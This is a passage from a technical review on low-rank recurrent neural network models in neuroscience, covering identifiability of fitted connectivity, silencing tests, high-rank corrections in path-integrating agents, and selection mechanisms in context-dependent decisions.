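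LINT's success with 1% of the units does not answer this objection, because Valente and colleagues measured how well the fits matched the activity, and the false line attractor also matched it. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) also finds that latent dynamics reconstructed from a very sparse sample can differ greatly from the true dynamics, even if one knows the recorded units' exact entries on the connectivity vectors. For linear models, *Probing the relationship between linear dynamical systems and low-rank recurrent neural network* finds that a few noisy neurons do not reveal the present latent state, so a good prediction must also use their past activity, but a low-rank network of those neurons uses only the latest step. In a simulation with one latent variable, the resulting error faded as the number of neurons increased from 3 to 100.

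Recording every unit does not remove the ambiguity either, because the rank-one network built from x* can store the same two states as the original in a different way. Kim and colleagues warn more generally that standard fits can contain structure the dynamics do not require. Their method, Connector, therefore estimates a distribution of weights instead of a single matrix, and chooses the distribution with the least structure that still produces the observed dynamics. The recordings still do not determine how widely the selection-vector entries vary around their mean, so the investigator has to choose that spread.

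Knowing which connections exist can narrow the range of possible models. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) fits models to a simulated zebrafish brain in which one population of neurons depends on input from another. An unconstrained model largely missed that input and relied on false recurrent connections within the receiving population. A second model received a map of which connections existed between the two populations, but not their strengths, and recovered the connections' signs and relative strengths. The models also recovered differently after the researchers pushed them into a saturated state. The unconstrained model oscillated as it recovered, while the simulated brain did not.

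### How far silencing answers the objection

Silencing units is a stronger test than matching more trials of the same kind, because it removes part of the recurrent input and produces activity that the low-rank network was not fitted to reproduce. The LINT experiment also tested a specific prediction, that each population would matter in only one context. A fit that had assigned signal selection to the wrong units would probably have failed this test, so the result is good evidence that the full-rank network selects its signals through those two populations.

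Silencing a population is weaker evidence about how the network remembers the selected signal. Suppose population 1 carries signal A into either a line attractor or a feedforward chain. Silencing population 1 removes signal A in both cases, and accuracy drops in the same context. To distinguish them, one could push the activity along the supposed line and wait. The displacement would remain in a line attractor but would move on and disappear in a chain. Qian and colleagues also consider direct perturbations of activity the most important check on a proposed attractor.

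The fitted network could also predict more specific effects than a loss of accuracy. In the earlier two-population example, silencing one population shortened the memory far more than silencing the other. Measuring how quickly the original network's memory decays after each silencing would test the feedback loop as well as the selection of signals. Langdon and Engel's changes to individual latent connections come closer to such a test, since each change tests a particular link in the circuit. However, the two changes they describe in detail concern the selection of signals and their effect on choice, not the memory.

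Silencing units is most necessary as a test when only a small part of the network is recorded, but it is also hardest to use then. If an investigator records 1% of a network, each fitted unit stands in for about a hundred original ones. Silencing half of the fitted units removes half of the fitted network's feedback, but silencing the same units in the original network removes only about 0.5% of it and may have no visible effect. A fair test would also have to silence the unrecorded members of the population, which the fit does not identify.

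Another option is to include perturbations in the data from the start. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) gives conditions under which recordings that include interventions determine the latent states up to a linear mixing and a shift. In the paper's human brain recordings, stimulation made some channels unusable. The result can still hold in such cases if the data also include periods without stimulation for every set of usable channels.

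## What higher-rank connectivity contributes

A low-rank model of a trained network may perform the task less accurately, fail on inputs outside the training range, or have a form that excludes the mechanism the original network uses. LINT keeps the smallest rank that matches the original activity well, but a close match on familiar trials is only weak evidence that the model will work on other inputs or can capture the original mechanism.

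Hawes and Nolan measured the first two in their simulated agents, whose main patterns of activity follow the agent's position on a track.

### Finding a reward by tracking speed

The track is 200 units long, with a reward zone between positions 95 and 105 and a dark section at each end. At each time step, the agent chooses whether to stop or move forward at a random speed. Its inputs are the speed of its last move, a signal that it has just received a reward, and a signal that it is in a dark section. On half the trials, another input marks the reward zone. On the other, uncued trials, the agent has to work out its position by adding up its speed, which is called path integration.

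Hawes and Nolan trained the agents by reinforcement learning, in which a network receives rewards and penalties instead of correct answers. They trained 162 networks, three for each of 54 combinations of network size, unit type and number of surrounding feedforward layers. They analyzed the networks that learned to collect more than 95% of the available reward, about half of the total. The main results come from a representative network with 512 units, whose units output zero for negative input and pass positive input unchanged. This network still found the reward when the experimenters halved or doubled the speeds, so it was not just counting time steps.

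They then used singular value decomposition to split the network's full-rank connectivity matrix into rank-one terms, which they called modes. The activity in a mode is the projection of the firing rates onto the mode's output vector. Activity in the first two modes closely followed the agent's location and contained almost no information about speed. Later modes carried less information about location, and some carried much more about speed.

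With only the first five modes, the network earned over 75% of the reward at the training speeds. On uncued trials, it still made its first stops around the reward zone, but it made too many stops after the zone. It needed at least 224 modes to earn more than 99% of the reward.

The deficit was larger at speeds not used in training. At half speed, a network of 128 modes earned no reward on uncued trials, because it either never stopped or tended to stop beyond the zone. At double speed, truncated networks stopped too early, and they needed more than 128 modes for their first stops to be as accurate as the full network's. This error would not have been clear from the reward alone, since a network of eight modes seemed to do better on uncued trials at double speed than at the training speeds.

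The activity showed a similar pattern. When Hawes and Nolan kept only its four largest dimensions and held the rest constant, the network could still track location but performed worse. It needed 15 dimensions to earn over 99% of the reward at the training speeds and more than 35 at new speeds. An analysis of only the few largest dimensions would have left out the sixth, which contained 4.1% of the variance. Holding that dimension constant cut uncued performance by 93%.

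### Correcting the location estimate one step later

Hawes and Nolan propose that the location estimate from the first two modes is wrong whenever the speed changes, and that many weak later modes correct the error at the next step.

A made-up example shows how this could produce the errors at new speeds. Suppose the typical training speed is 1 and the first two modes add 1.4s − 0.4 to the location estimate when the speed is s. At the next step, the later modes add 0.4 times the difference between 1 and the previous speed. The last column gives the stopping place of an agent without the later modes, if it starts tracking at position 30 and aims for 95:

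| Speed | First two modes add | Later modes add | Total | Stops without correction at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 138 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 95 |
| 2 | 2.4 | −0.4 | 2.0 | 84 |

As in the truncated networks, the uncorrected agent goes too far at half speed and stops too early at double speed.

To test the proposal, Hawes and Nolan ran the agent at a constant speed and changed it for one step. In the full network, activity in the first two modes moved away from the value for the true location and returned at the next step. When they cut the network to two modes just before that next step, the activity did not return, and the direction of the error depended on the agent's location. Keeping four modes reduced the error, but matching the full network required more than 224 modes.

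They also rewrote the matrix as a table of connections between modes. The first two modes had strong connections to themselves and received many weak connections from the later ones. On uncued trials at half speed, deleting the self-connection of mode 1 or mode 2 reduced the reward to zero, while deleting the self-connection of any mode from the fourth onwards had no effect. Deleting the connections from later modes to mode 1 or mode 2 also quickly brought the reward to zero, but deleting the inputs to a later mode left the reward above 99%.

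These deletions show that the first two modes depend on activity outside their own directions. They are weaker evidence that high-rank connections deliver the correction. In the notation used earlier for singular value decomposition, with h for the vector of firing rates, the recurrent input along the first output vector is

```
a_1ᵀ J h = s_1 b_1ᵀ h
```

The a vectors are perpendicular, so the connection from mode j to mode 1 is just s_1 b_1ᵀ a_j. This connection belongs to the first rank-one term, so truncating to rank two keeps it. Truncation removes the recurrent input along every direction other than a_1 and a_2.

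In the single-step test, the full and truncated networks therefore receive the same recurrent input along the first two output vectors. Their activity along those vectors can differ only because input along the other directions changes which units are above zero. Over many steps, the later modes also maintain activity that the first two modes take as input. Hawes and Nolan do not discuss this. It does not change their finding that this network needs its later modes, but it suggests that those later modes work partly by controlling which units are active.

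The same pattern appeared in a two-dimensional task. The agent used inputs for speed, head direction and nearby walls to navigate a maze in which one of five context cues specified the reward zone. With 16 modes, it earned the maximum reward on cued trials but only part of it on uncued ones. With 64 modes, it earned the maximum on both, but it took less efficient routes, and location was harder to decode from its activity. After a single-step change in speed, the error in the first mode stayed below 0.2 activity units in the full network but exceeded 1.0 in the network cut to rank two. Hawes and Nolan do not report how truncated networks performed over whole maze trials at half or double speed.

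### Could a low-rank network generalise as well?

Hawes and Nolan truncated trained matrices but did not train any networks under a rank limit or fit low-rank networks to the agents' activity. Their results therefore show what a particular trained network uses, not that every low-rank network would fail at new speeds. Even for that network, 224 may be an overestimate, because LINT and operative dimensions both found smaller descriptions than truncation did on other tasks.

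A simple construction, which is not in their paper, suggests that the one-dimensional task does not require high rank. Take a rank-one network of the same type of unit, with positive entries on the output vector m and an overlap of 1 between m and the selection vector n. Let the weights of the speed input equal m, and let those of the dark-section signal equal −Bm, where B is large. If the network starts at rest, its firing rates are always κ times m, and

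```
κ(t) = max( 0, κ(t−1) + s(t) − B d(t) )
```

where s is the speed and d is 1 in a dark section and 0 elsewhere. The dark section resets κ to zero. On the track, κ adds up the distance exactly, whatever the speed. A second rank-one term, acting on a separate group of units, could remember that the agent has already received its reward. The feedforward layers could then use these two variables to choose between stopping and going.

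Such weights exist, but training might not find them. Suppose the overlap is 0.99 instead of 1, so that κ slowly leaks. At a speed of one unit per step, κ is 48 instead of 65 when the agent reaches the reward zone. The feedforward layers can learn to stop the agent at 48, so the leak does no harm during training. But at half speed, the agent would run off the end of the track before κ reached 48, and at double speed it would stop about ten units early. A network trained at one range of speeds may therefore have a leak that makes it fail at another. The truncated networks made the same kinds of error, so small changes that truncation made to the feedback loop may explain some of their failure.

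Training can also produce a network whose rank differs from what the task needs. *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks* (2025) finds that gradient descent produces low-rank solutions on integration tasks when training changes the network substantially, although accurate high-rank solutions exist. One of these is a chain of N units in which each unit excites only the next. The chain has rank N − 1, and its error shrinks exponentially as N grows. Hawes and Nolan say it is unclear why reinforcement learning led their agents to a solution that combines a low-rank core with high-rank corrections.

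The direct test would be to train agents with the rank limited to two, five, ten and so on, then run them at half and double speed. One could also fit low-rank networks to the full-rank agent's activity at the training speeds and test them the same way. If the trained networks generalised and the fitted ones did not, the failure would be due to the fitting rather than to low rank in general. If both failed at every rank below about a hundred, the case for high-rank connectivity would be much stronger.

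An easier check is possible with Hawes and Nolan's existing sweep, which included networks of 64 units, whose rank cannot exceed 64. If any of these networks find the uncued reward at half speed, the task does not require more than 128 modes.

Poor results from rank-limited training could still reflect either a failure of training or a limit on what low-rank weights can do. Gu and colleagues associate explicit low-rank factorisation of the weights with optimisation problems. Starting some networks from a hand-built solution would help to distinguish these explanations.

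### What happened when researchers trained at low rank

The closest published experiment to this test uses timing tasks. Beiran, Meirhaeghe and colleagues (2023), in *Parametric control of flexible timing through low-dimensional neural manifolds*, trained low-rank and unconstrained networks to produce a ramp that reached a threshold after a specified interval. They then tested both kinds of network outside the training range:

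| What specifies the interval | Rank limit | Low-rank networks | Unconstrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of a constant input | 2 | Extrapolated | Stopped producing a ramp |
| Time between two pulses | 3 | Did not extrapolate | Did not extrapolate |
| Time between two pulses, with a constant input indicating the likely range | 3 | Extrapolated when the constant input also changed | Responded only weakly to the constant input |

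All the networks handled new intervals within the training range. In the second task, neither kind could produce an interval much longer than the longest one it had learned. In the third task, the constant input had only two values during training, one for intervals of 800 to 1,550 milliseconds and the other for 1,600 to 3,100. Raising it above these values let the low-rank networks produce longer intervals than any they had been trained on, up to a limit that varied between networks.

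The low-dimensional dynamics explain this generalisation. In the low-rank networks, the constant input shifted the activity along a separate direction and changed its speed, but left the shape of its path almost unchanged. A stronger input therefore slowed the same computation. Beiran and colleagues caution that other constraints on training might produce equally good or better generalisation. For example, Costacurta and colleagues improved extrapolation on the pulse task at rank three by adding gates to the rank-one terms.

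Tumma, Lechner and colleagues (2023) found in *Leveraging Low-Rank and Sparse Recurrent Connectivity for Robust Closed-Loop Control* that high rank helped under familiar conditions, while low rank helped when conditions changed. They trained networks to imitate an expert player and then let them play on their own. In the submarine game Seaquest, high-rank gated networks played best under the original conditions, but low-rank gated networks did best on average across five altered versions of the game. Across the types of network they tested, low-rank versions often matched or beat higher-rank ones under the altered conditions.

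They attribute part of this pattern to memory. Low-rank networks tended to have recurrent weights that let past inputs fade faster, which suits a game where the last few frames contain most of what a player needs. This would harm path integration, where losing early movements shifts the location estimate. A low-rank limit can therefore improve or impair behaviour on new inputs, depending on whether the dynamics it favours suit the task.

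### A selection mechanism that rank one excludes

A low-rank model can also make the right choices in every condition and still misrepresent the step at which the network selects the relevant signal. Zhang, Feng and Min (2025) examined this problem in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, using a task where rats hear pulses that vary in side and pitch. In one context the rat reports which side produced more pulses, and in the other it reports whether more pulses were high or low.

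Context can change how strongly each signal drives the decision variable when the signal first enters the network, which Zhang and colleagues call input modulation. Alternatively, both signals can enter equally strongly in both contexts, and context can change how the recurrent connections process them afterwards. Zhang and colleagues call this selection vector modulation. They use "selection vector" as Mante and colleagues do, to mean the left eigenvector, not n.

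A rank-one network can use only input modulation. The coupling from a signal with input vector I to its single latent variable is

```
(1/N) Σ_i n_i φ′(x_i) I_i
```

and context can change only the gains φ′. The earlier fixed-point analysis described the network by its currents, which attaches the gains to n and makes the left eigenvector change with context. Zhang and colleagues describe it by its firing rates, which attaches them to I and leaves the left eigenvector fixed. The sum is the same either way. Since a signal reaches the decision variable in one step, context has no later step on which to act.

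At higher rank, a signal can first drive an intermediate latent variable, which then drives the decision. The total coupling is the direct one plus the product of the two couplings along the indirect path. Here is a made-up example:

```
                  direct + (signal to intermediate) × (intermediate to decision)
Signal relevant:     0.3 + 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.9
Signal irrelevant:   0.1 + 1.0 × 0.0 = 0.1
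```

The direct path contributes 0.2 of the 0.8 difference between contexts through input modulation, and the second step of the indirect path contributes the other 0.6. A rank-one network can also have total couplings of 0.9 and 0.1, as in the earlier two-population example, but it has to produce the whole difference through input modulation.

Zhang and colleagues built a rank-three network that relied entirely on the later step, with one latent variable for the decision and an intermediate one for each signal. It still needed several populations, because context could change the later couplings only through the units' gains. Under Mante and colleagues' analysis, its average activity looked much like that of a rank-one network. The irrelevant signal was clearly visible in both, so its presence in a recording does not rule out input modulation.

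They then measured the mechanism in 3,892 networks trained without a rank limit. To measure how many terms dominate the connectivity, they divided the sum of the squared singular values by the largest squared singular value. Networks with a higher ratio tended to do a larger share of the selection after the input had entered (rank correlation 0.92). They had predicted this because only connections that start at an input can support input modulation, whereas higher-dimensional connectivity provides many more connections at later steps.

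The later mechanism was also visible in the activity. In a network whose connectivity had few dominant terms, a unit's response to a pulse mostly either faded like the input or lasted like the decision. In a network with many dominant terms, some responses grew and then faded before the choice. The amount of such activity had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the share of later selection. However, Zhang and colleagues constructed two networks with the same activity but different selection mechanisms, so activity alone is not always enough to identify the mechanism.

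A rank-one fit can reveal only a limited amount about how a network makes context-dependent decisions. When Valente, Pillow and Ostojic fitted a rank-one network to a full-rank one, the model's form required selection to happen at the input. Silencing the two populations confirmed that they mattered in different contexts, but a network that selects at a later step could depend on its populations in the same way. Fits of rank two and three would allow an intermediate step, and one could then change the coupling at that step in the original network to see whether its choices change too. A rule that keeps the smallest adequate rank may exclude this step if the intermediate activity is brief and leaving it out adds little to the total error.

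The choice of model matters even more when individuals solve the same task differently. The pulse task and the distinction between the two mechanisms come from *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* (Pagan, Tang and colleagues, 2024). According to Zhang and colleagues, that work revealed how the selection process may vary from rat to rat. If a rank-one model were fitted to each rat separately, every rat would appear to use input modulation.
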